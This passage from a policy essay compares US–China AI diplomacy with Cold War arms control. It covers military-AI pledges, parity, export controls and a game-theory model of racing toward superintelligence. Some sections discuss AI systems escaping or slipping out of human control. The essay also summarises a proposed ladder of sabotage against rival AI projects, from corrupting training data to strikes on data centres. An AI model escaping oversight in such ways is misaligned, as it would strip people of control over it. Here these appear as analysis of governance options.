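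Accounting for chips is also less likely to reveal misuse than accounting for uranium. To make a bomb from reactor fuel, a country must take material out of the civilian system or enrich it further, and either step can show up in the accounts. A chip that has trained a dangerous model is still in its rack, so even a perfect count would not reveal the misuse. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had done, and methods for keeping such records are mostly experimental. Anyone who has the finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its training required, so a register of chips could help governments control who trains powerful models but not who has them.

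Mallaby therefore applies the 1968 bargain to models as well as chips. He proposes that the United States and China help supply AI to every country that wants it, on condition that nobody releases dangerous models with open weights. He argues that most countries would have to accept, because they depend on American chips and data centres and only China has any hope of building an alternative. As in 1968, this would be an agreement between two rivals about everyone else. It would not restrict what either government built for itself, so it could work without a cap on the civilian economy.

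McGuire agrees that open release is dangerous, but doubts that China would be a reliable partner. He says Chinese officials regard arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. American rules against publishing model weights might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. He also points out that China joined the 1968 treaty only in 1992. The treaty survived without China, but China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. A supplier that stayed outside an AI agreement could do more damage, because publishing a model makes it available to everyone at once.

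### Limiting uses and leaving the technology alone

Governments can also answer the dual-use objection by banning a use of a technology instead of the technology itself. The Soviet R-7 rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 was designed as an intercontinental missile. Ten years later, the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not limit satellite launches. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon but lets industry make millions of tonnes of chlorine a year. Inspectors visit civilian plants that handle the most worrying chemicals, but these visits cannot stop a government from using a common chemical as a weapon. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the treaty's organization later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on towns.

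The superpowers even cooperated quietly on making their weapons safer. McGuire gives the example of permissive action links, coded locks that keep a stolen nuclear weapon from working but don't reduce the size of an arsenal. American engineers developed them, and he says Washington cooperated with Moscow on the technology because neither wanted a rogue officer or a thief to set off a weapon.

Biden and Xi made a similar statement about AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, according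 to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he also said neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine, and he called the principle a good place to start.

The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already went further. In that policy, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision. A government could comply with it and still let AI interpret the radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving the leader a few minutes to approve it.

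### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The claim about the November 2026 meeting is broader and comes from an interview. The day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip. He also said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their technological lead. The agreement he described limits one use of AI without limiting the race, which is the simplest form of the second reply.

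The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety but says nothing more specific than that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase he had already used at the White House in September. Xinhua reports this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two men. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but the published text does not commit Beijing to what Bessent described.

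Trump was vaguer than his Treasury secretary, saying at a press conference on the day of the interview that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the military pledge would work.

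The wording of the pledge makes a large practical difference. In the same interview, Bessent gave a third version, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a person involved. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx guns, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. Bessent's first wording, about "any" military decision, might forbid this if the gun used AI, but the other two probably would not. The third wording would also allow an officer to launch a thousand drones and let them choose whom to kill, because a person would have been involved in the launch.

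### What the pledges require anyone to do

Neither pledge is a treaty, and no one signed or ratified a text. The pledges include no inspections or penalties, and they don't require either government to change a weapon, report to the other or pass a law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each attack.

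Outsiders could hardly check compliance. A remotely operated drone looks the same as an autonomous one, and the software that advises a general is even harder to observe. Such pledges therefore depend on each government wanting to keep them. Governments seem fairly likely to want to keep a pledge about nuclear weapons, since a leader who let a machine decide whether to launch them would lose control over so important a decision.

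Even in nuclear launch decisions, there is some temptation to automate. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the line to the General Staff went dead, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. According to people who worked on it, the designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version. A country that feared a sudden attack on its leaders might reconsider full automation.

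The temptation to let weapons act without people is much stronger on an ordinary battlefield. If an enemy jams the radio link to a group of drones, their commander can either lose the attack or let the drones finish it alone, and the side that lets them finish may win. A promise to keep people involved would then be a military disadvantage, which the Lima statement was not. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, and nothing that either government has published about Shenzhen would require him to change them.

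## Is agreement possible without a recognised balance of power?

A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions constrains a country about equally whether its AI is the best in the world or a year behind. A ceiling depends more on relative strength, because it fixes how much each side can have. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first ceilings on nuclear arms in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up, and many people conclude that rivals need a recognised balance before they can limit anything. The United States is ahead of China in AI, and the two have no agreed way to measure the lead.

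### What parity did for SALT

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. By the end of 1969, when the SALT talks had just opened, it had about as many as the United States. A freeze in 1962 would have required Moscow to give up its chance to catch up, while equal limits would have required Washington to scrap most of its missiles or let the Soviet Union build many more. By 1972 the two governments could agree to a ceiling close to the numbers they already had.

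The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972, so the balance did not have to be exact. Both countries already had so many warheads that adding more made little difference. Pentagon analysts estimated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads landing on the Soviet Union would kill about 30 per cent of its people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise those figures to 39 and 77 per cent. A government that was sure of delivering 400 could therefore accept a modest gap, an error in counting or a little cheating. Parity mattered largely because it meant that each country could do this kind of damage to the other.

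### Agreements between unequals

In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet that year they set up the hotline and signed the test ban. Neither agreement fixed a ratio between their forces, and the test ban left both free to enlarge their arsenals. An accidental war would have ruined both countries, so the hotline was as useful to the weaker side as to the stronger.

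Unequal powers have also agreed on arms ceilings, but the weaker side has tended to want better terms later. Japan left the Washington naval system after twelve years, and Russia has tried to recover some of what Gorbachev conceded in START. Parity seems to make a ceiling easier to accept and keep, whereas measures against accidents require only that both sides fear the same danger.

### What China has refused and what it has accepted

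In June 2020 American negotiators in Vienna put Chinese flags beside empty chairs to show that Beijing had turned down nuclear talks with them and the Russians. The next month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The ministry's reasons for refusing have changed little since. It says that the United States and Russia own the great majority of the world's warheads and must cut first, and that China keeps only the minimum its security requires and has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

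The argument about numbers is serious. A common ceiling at New START's 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, and a freeze would lock it in far below the United States and Russia. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because a country with few missiles depends heavily on hiding them. But China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum, and Beijing has not said where the growth will stop.

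China gave a different reason when it announced on 17 July 2024 that it was holding off on another round of arms control talks with the United States. The two countries had met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control consultations in almost five years. China's foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had spoiled the political atmosphere for the talks. China was linking arms control to another dispute, as Kosygin did when he cited Vietnam at Glassboro, and equal arsenals would not have removed its complaint.

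Xi still uses the language of linkage, calling in Shenzhen for a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Taiwan question directly affects that stability. Schelling and Halperin used the term "strategic stability" in a much narrower sense.

China has nevertheless accepted several agreements from a weaker position. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, after 45 tests of its own and more than 1,000 by the United States, but neither country has ratified it. In 1998 the two governments promised not to aim their strategic missiles at each other, though nobody could verify this. In September 2024, two months after suspending the arms control talks, China warned Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Two months later, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear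 weapons. China has thus resisted ceilings on its forces much more firmly than warnings, pledges and a ban that applied to all countries equally.

### How far behind is Chinese AI?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but American companies often keep their best models unreleased for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to Epoch's estimate. Amodei, who can see his own company's unreleased models, says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

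An estimate based on computing power gives a longer lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead by distilling American models. ChinaTalk suspects that they gain a little more in other ways, such as buying older training data at a fraction of the price.

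These figures differ because they measure different things: the models on sale, the models in the laboratory, and what China could do without American models to learn from. The balance could also be measured by compute or by applications. Anthropic, which campaigns for controls on chip exports, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will be strongest in applications, because the country already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. The post says Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts weaker models in the meantime.

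Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination. Pentagon analysts could answer the equivalent question about warheads, but nobody can answer it for AI. Even a nine-month lead would be intolerable if it were long enough to invent a decisive weapon, but it might hardly matter if new abilities took years to reach factories and armies.

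The measured gap would also make a ceiling on compute hard to negotiate now. A freeze would keep the ratio at 16 to 1, much as a missile freeze in 1962 would have kept the Soviet Union behind. An equal ceiling at the American level would not restrain China, and one at the Chinese level would make American companies give up fifteen of every sixteen chips. A limit on the speed of AI development would not require the two countries to agree on compute levels, although it would leave the United States ahead.

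But a country can lose much of its compute without losing much of its lead. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling counts the same, a doubling adds a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead. ChinaTalk argues along these lines that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would also have less to learn from, so a waiting period would seem to shrink the American lead less than it would if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress.

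Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the American lead is too short in any case. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that Washington probably needs an agreement with China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

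Two countries can be vulnerable to each other without being equal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China are already in this position in AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

If the United States tried to build superintelligence before anyone else, it might lose control of the system, which would endanger China along with everyone else, or keep control, which would leave China at the mercy of the United States. Beijing would have reason to wreck the project either way, and Washington would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. A government that expected its project to be wrecked would not attempt it.

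*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI projects. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Above that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The paper argues that the lower rungs would usually be enough, because training runs are unpredictable and sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still not keep out a disloyal employee.

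Hendrycks and his co-authors also borrow from the ABM Treaty, proposing that governments agree not to fortify data centres. Governments would build data centres far from cities and state in advance what kind of attack each kind of project would provoke. Inspections would help a rival avoid attacking a site that only served customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance.

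Deterrence by sabotage does not depend on a balance in AI, because a country whose models are nine months behind can still attack a data centre's cooling system. Its main weakness is that the attacker has to find the right target. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company could use a new model to improve its successor with a few per cent of the chips at one site, which would be hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the moratorium because nobody could detect cheating, but a saboteur would have to detect the same activity. They reply that spies can get into most companies, and that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. Spies may well find out more than satellites can show, but a government acting on a spy's report could still attack a harmless project.

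Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. American and Soviet leaders hoped never to fire their missiles. A government that relied on sabotage would have to act before its rival finished, based on a guess about its progress, and perhaps do so again every few months. The computer worm Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A company whose data centre burned down could still have copies of its AI model elsewhere.

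The historical record makes the threat of attack look weaker. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, during the test ban talks in Moscow, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first weapon fifteen months later. The United States did not attack then, when it was overwhelmingly stronger, so Beijing has some reason to doubt that it would attack a nuclear-armed China over a training run. Leaders might take a greater risk to prevent superintelligence than to prevent one more bomb, but an attack on American or Chinese soil could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

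### A leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute preprint that a commentator used against Amodei, models the choice without sabotage. Two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or restrains itself. A country that restrains itself and still wins has a safe system. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which harms both countries equally. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers.

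If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When Δ and σ are both 0.2, the leader wins 73 per cent of the time and the follower 27 per cent. A country that races alone shifts the lead by 0.15 in its favour. The follower's chance therefore rises to 44 per cent if only it races and falls to 15 per cent if only the leader does.

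Suppose the winner takes everything, so a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss nothing, and losing control would cost each country 100 points. If both restrain themselves, the follower has a 27 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 27 points. If it races against a restrained leader, its chance of winning rises to 44 per cent, but a win then carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Such a win is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 points on average, so the follower can expect 31 points and it races. If losing control would cost 200 points, a win by racing is worth only 55 points on average. The follower can then expect 24 points from racing, so it does better to restrain itself.

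The table gives every combination, with the leader's expected points before the follower's.

| Cost of losing control | Both restrain | Only the follower races | Only the leader races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 / 27 | 53 / 34 | 66 / 8 | 55 / 15 | Both race |
| 100 | 73 / 27 | 50 / 31 | 60 / 2 | 47 / 8 | Only the follower races |
| 200 | 73 / 27 | 43 / 24 | 47 / −11 | 32 / −7 | Both restrain |

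The leader restrains itself once the harm from a disaster passes about 70 points, whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway. The follower joins in only above about 157 points. If the leader raced, the follower's threshold would rise to about 363 points, because its own caution would lower the risk of disaster only from 15 per cent to 13. So the follower's fear of disaster has much more effect when it can count on the leader's restraint.

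In the model, the size of the lead affects when each side will accept restraint. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the follower accepts it only above 210 points. If the two sides are level, each prefers joint restraint above 76 points, but up to about 216 points each will race if it thinks the other is racing. A balance therefore makes agreement attractive at a lower level of fear, but the two sides still need a way to reassure each other, such as satellites provided for SALT. By the model's formula, a chip shortage that widened the gap could make agreement harder, which goes further than the objection in The New Indian Express.

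How much the winner gains matters as much as fear does. If the loser kept 30 points instead of nothing, the follower would join in at about 80 points instead of 157. In Washington, however, Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter". The commentator notes that such remarks assume the largest possible advantage for the winner.

These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. A lead of 0.2 does not correspond to any number of months. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and it assumes that each country makes one choice, that both fear disaster equally and that neither can cheat.

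*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In its model, the follower is equally likely to suffer total loss whatever it does. Its expected loss is therefore the same whether or not it races, so it races for the prize however bad the disaster would be. This assumption fits a country that cannot influence its rival, and a similar situation arises in the Leuven model when the leader is racing. An agreement that both sides believed in would make the Leuven assumption more realistic, so fear helps more to sustain an agreement than to start one.

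Doubts about the value of winning could also weaken the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung, who also worked on the Leuven preprint, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a country has a decisive advantage only if somebody there stays in control of its best systems. Keeping control becomes less likely when AI systems rapidly build better ones, so winning is worth somewhat less even if nobody else is racing. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

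### What each government says it fears

Fear of losing control of AI could help bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement, as the threat of mutual destruction did in SALT, but only if both governments felt it strongly and each believed that the other did. American and Soviet leaders knew from Hiroshima and their own tests what a nuclear weapon could do. AI agents that escaped control have so far done little damage, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The danger also comes from a country's own laboratories, so a government can reduce part of it by regulating them without its rival's consent, whereas nothing Washington did at home would have removed the Soviet missiles.

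Leaders may also fear losing to a rival more than losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Its scientists worried that the first test might set the atmosphere on fire, and the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

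Trump has mostly spoken about the risk of falling behind. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that the United States was leading China and should stay there. The next day he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Bessent has been more willing to discuss safety with China, but he also insists on keeping the American lead.

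Xi's formula about keeping AI under human control comes closer to expressing a fear of losing control than anything Trump has said, though it doesn't commit China to anything specific. Other Chinese officials have emphasised a threat from abroad. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, wrote in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could endanger China's political and ideological security and its critical information systems. The Korea Times reports that he also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their AI advantage to hold back innovation elsewhere. In the Leuven model, a warning like Chen's raises the stakes of losing the race, which makes restraint harder.

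The foreign ministry has not taken a position on pacing itself. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in response to Amodei's essay that "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Global Times argued in its editorial for lifting restrictions because excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. An American reader could dismiss this as a bargaining tactic, but Beijing can dismiss safety arguments that come with chip controls for the same reason. Falcucci cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

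Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint halt more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the summits and safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump's remarks suggest that the question remains open even there.

There is also some evidence from China, though it points more to a willingness to talk than to alarm about AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that Beijing had begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, while also treating AI as an engine of economic growth. They describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was founded in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions.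 Its members include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who take part in the international dialogues, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. At that point the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem equipped to test models itself.

Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it takes the danger seriously, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This sequence fits the Leuven model, in which the follower's restraint depends largely on the leader's. It would also require Trump to stop AI development before China had promised anything, although he has called such a stop part of a conspiracy.

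## Can a country withhold technology from a rival and still reach safety agreements with it?

Lifland would have the United States open negotiations by restraining itself. Amodei would also restrain China, by denying it advanced chips, while bargaining with it. The Cold War shows that a country can do both, because the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two sides signed their arms agreements. It is much less clear whether withholding technology helped.

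### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its main allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which was based in Paris and had no founding treaty. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, and each government used its own licensing system to keep those goods from communist countries. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse.

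Détente loosened the embargo without ending it. In 1969 Congress told the government to encourage peaceful trade with the Soviet bloc, and during the 1970s the United States often asked CoCom for exceptions. The embargo was still in force when the superpowers signed SALT, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and START I. In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, but Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the missile treaty five months later.

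CoCom had little effect on whether Moscow could sign arms control agreements, because the Soviet Union could build missiles and warheads without Western machines, although the embargo made some of them worse or more expensive. AI chips are closer to what governments would want to limit. If China accepted a limit on the pace of AI development while the chip controls remained, it would be agreeing to stay in a position the controls had helped create.

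CoCom, which closed in 1994, kept a stricter list for China than for the Soviet Union between 1952 and 1957. In the 1980s its members relaxed their rules for China because they wanted it as a counterweight to Moscow. So Beijing has already seen Western governments tighten and loosen export controls for political reasons.

### Grain and ball bearings

Under his policy of linkage, Kissinger wanted to reward Moscow with trade credits and lower tariffs as it became more helpful over Berlin, Vietnam and arms control. In his memoirs he wrote that issues become linked either because a diplomat ties them together on purpose or because a country's conduct in one place makes it impossible to do business with it elsewhere.

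In July 1972, six weeks after the Moscow summit, the Nixon administration agreed to sell the Soviet Union at least $750 million worth of grain over three years, partly on American credit. American officials did not fully realise that the Soviet harvest was failing. Soviet buyers dealt quietly with one company after another and within weeks had bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop. Export subsidies on the sale cost American taxpayers about $300 million, and food prices rose at home.

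The grain sales may have given Brezhnev a reason to protect détente. But Washington agreed to them without knowing how badly Moscow needed the grain, and so got less in return than it might have. American farmers also wanted the sales, which made it hard for any president to threaten to stop them.

The same year, the administration let the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for finishing miniature ball bearings, which go into the gyroscopes of missile guidance systems. The Kennedy administration had stopped a smaller sale in 1961. Critics of détente later blamed the machines for the growing accuracy of Soviet missiles.

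The evidence that the grinders improved Soviet missiles is thin. The Soviet Union began testing its first missiles with independently aimed warheads in 1973, too soon for the machines to have shaped their design, and those early missiles were not very accurate. Similar machines were also on sale in Europe and Japan. The grinders may still have helped Soviet factories make good bearings in quantity for later missiles. Outsiders could not settle the matter, and Washington could not get the machines back. A government that sells advanced chips as a reward would run the same risk.

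### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods normal American tariffs. Two months earlier, Moscow had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews who wanted to go to Israel. Senator Jackson, a critic of SALT, and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

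Quiet pressure had been working. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year, up from about 1,000 in 1970. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson published letters describing what they expected of Moscow, and Jackson told reporters he wanted 60,000 exit visas a year. Gromyko wrote to Kissinger to deny that his government had promised any such thing. Congress passed the amendment in December, along with a low ceiling on credits. The Soviet Union cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975, and only about 13,000 Jews left that year.

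American and Soviet arms talks continued despite disputes over trade and technology. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok a month before Congress voted, in December 1974, to restrict trade benefits for the Soviet Union, and their negotiators kept working after the vote. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS after Soviet courts had convicted several dissidents. He and Brezhnev signed SALT II eleven months later. Moscow seems to have judged each arms agreement largely on its own merits.

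Jackson–Vanik also shows how hard it can be to lift a trade restriction once it is law. Russians could emigrate freely by the early 1990s, but Congress did not exempt Russia until 2012. If Congress wrote chip controls into law, a president could not easily offer to relax them in return for an AI agreement.

### Afghanistan

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain, persuaded CoCom to stop granting the Soviet Union most exceptions to its export controls, and asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. Argentina and other countries replaced much of the lost grain, and Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. The last Soviet troops did not leave Afghanistan until 1989.

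Kissinger thought diplomats could not control this kind of linkage. Whatever Carter wanted, the Senate would hardly have approved a treaty with Moscow that winter. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise block an AI treaty that needed the Senate's consent, but a less formal arrangement might survive it, as the unratified SALT II limits did.

### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, presented the company's case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), argues that China falls well short only in chips. It has plenty of researchers and more than enough electricity, having added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and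 that companies probably made about a hundred times as many. He therefore wanted Washington to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the somewhat weaker H200 from China, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

Chhabra also told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party sought dominance in technology, not coexistence, and would buy American products only until it could make its own. If he is right, Beijing would probably keep an agreement on AI only as long as it needed one, which is a problem for the part of Amodei's plan that depends on such an agreement.

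Amodei gave a different reason in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. He told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down, but if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He argued that moving faster would widen the lead but leave less time for care, whereas export controls would widen it by slowing China. He expected China to match American chips in 10 to 15 years, long after the critical period, which he thought would end by 2030 at the latest.

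In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to block sales and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The government did much of this two months later.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia, for example. The Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover renting computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant change from that advice.

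Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 0.5% of the 160,000 chips a large training run might need, so the limit is far below what the most advanced models require.

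The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for American-owned companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. These records would be useful to anyone monitoring an AI agreement, but they cover only one side.

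The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule on remote access to GPUs. So Bessent's department was responsible for the tightest chip controls yet while he led the AI dialogue with He Lifeng. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

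China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion". The scholar Chen Hong blamed the rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). He had some grounds, since Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and Nvidia's chief executive, the main opponent of the controls, had resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

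Beijing then did little. Its account of the summit does not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, as saying that China was "having some patience" and still had many options. China has a lot at stake. The same article cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

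### Do controls make an agreement possible?

Amodei's reasoning in the 2025 interview doesn't fully support his plan. A lead would let American companies slow down for a while on their own, but it gives China no obvious reason to sign anything. When Schneider asked about cooperation with China, Amodei said it would require truly compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. Without such evidence, he thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, which he considered worth having.

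The US lead in AI has also turned out to be small. Amodei now thinks it is rarely more than a year, so the six-month pause in his example would usually take up at least half of it. Chhabra responds that the question is how much shorter the lead would be without export controls. Estimates that Chinese companies lack compute more than anything else support him. The controls therefore probably protect the lead, and with it some time for safety work.

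Washington negotiated the 1972 arms limits while the CoCom embargo protected its lead in electronics, but the main American concession was a limit on the Safeguard missile defense system. The embargo gave Moscow something to bargain for only if Washington offered to relax it.

### The original "Cold War script"

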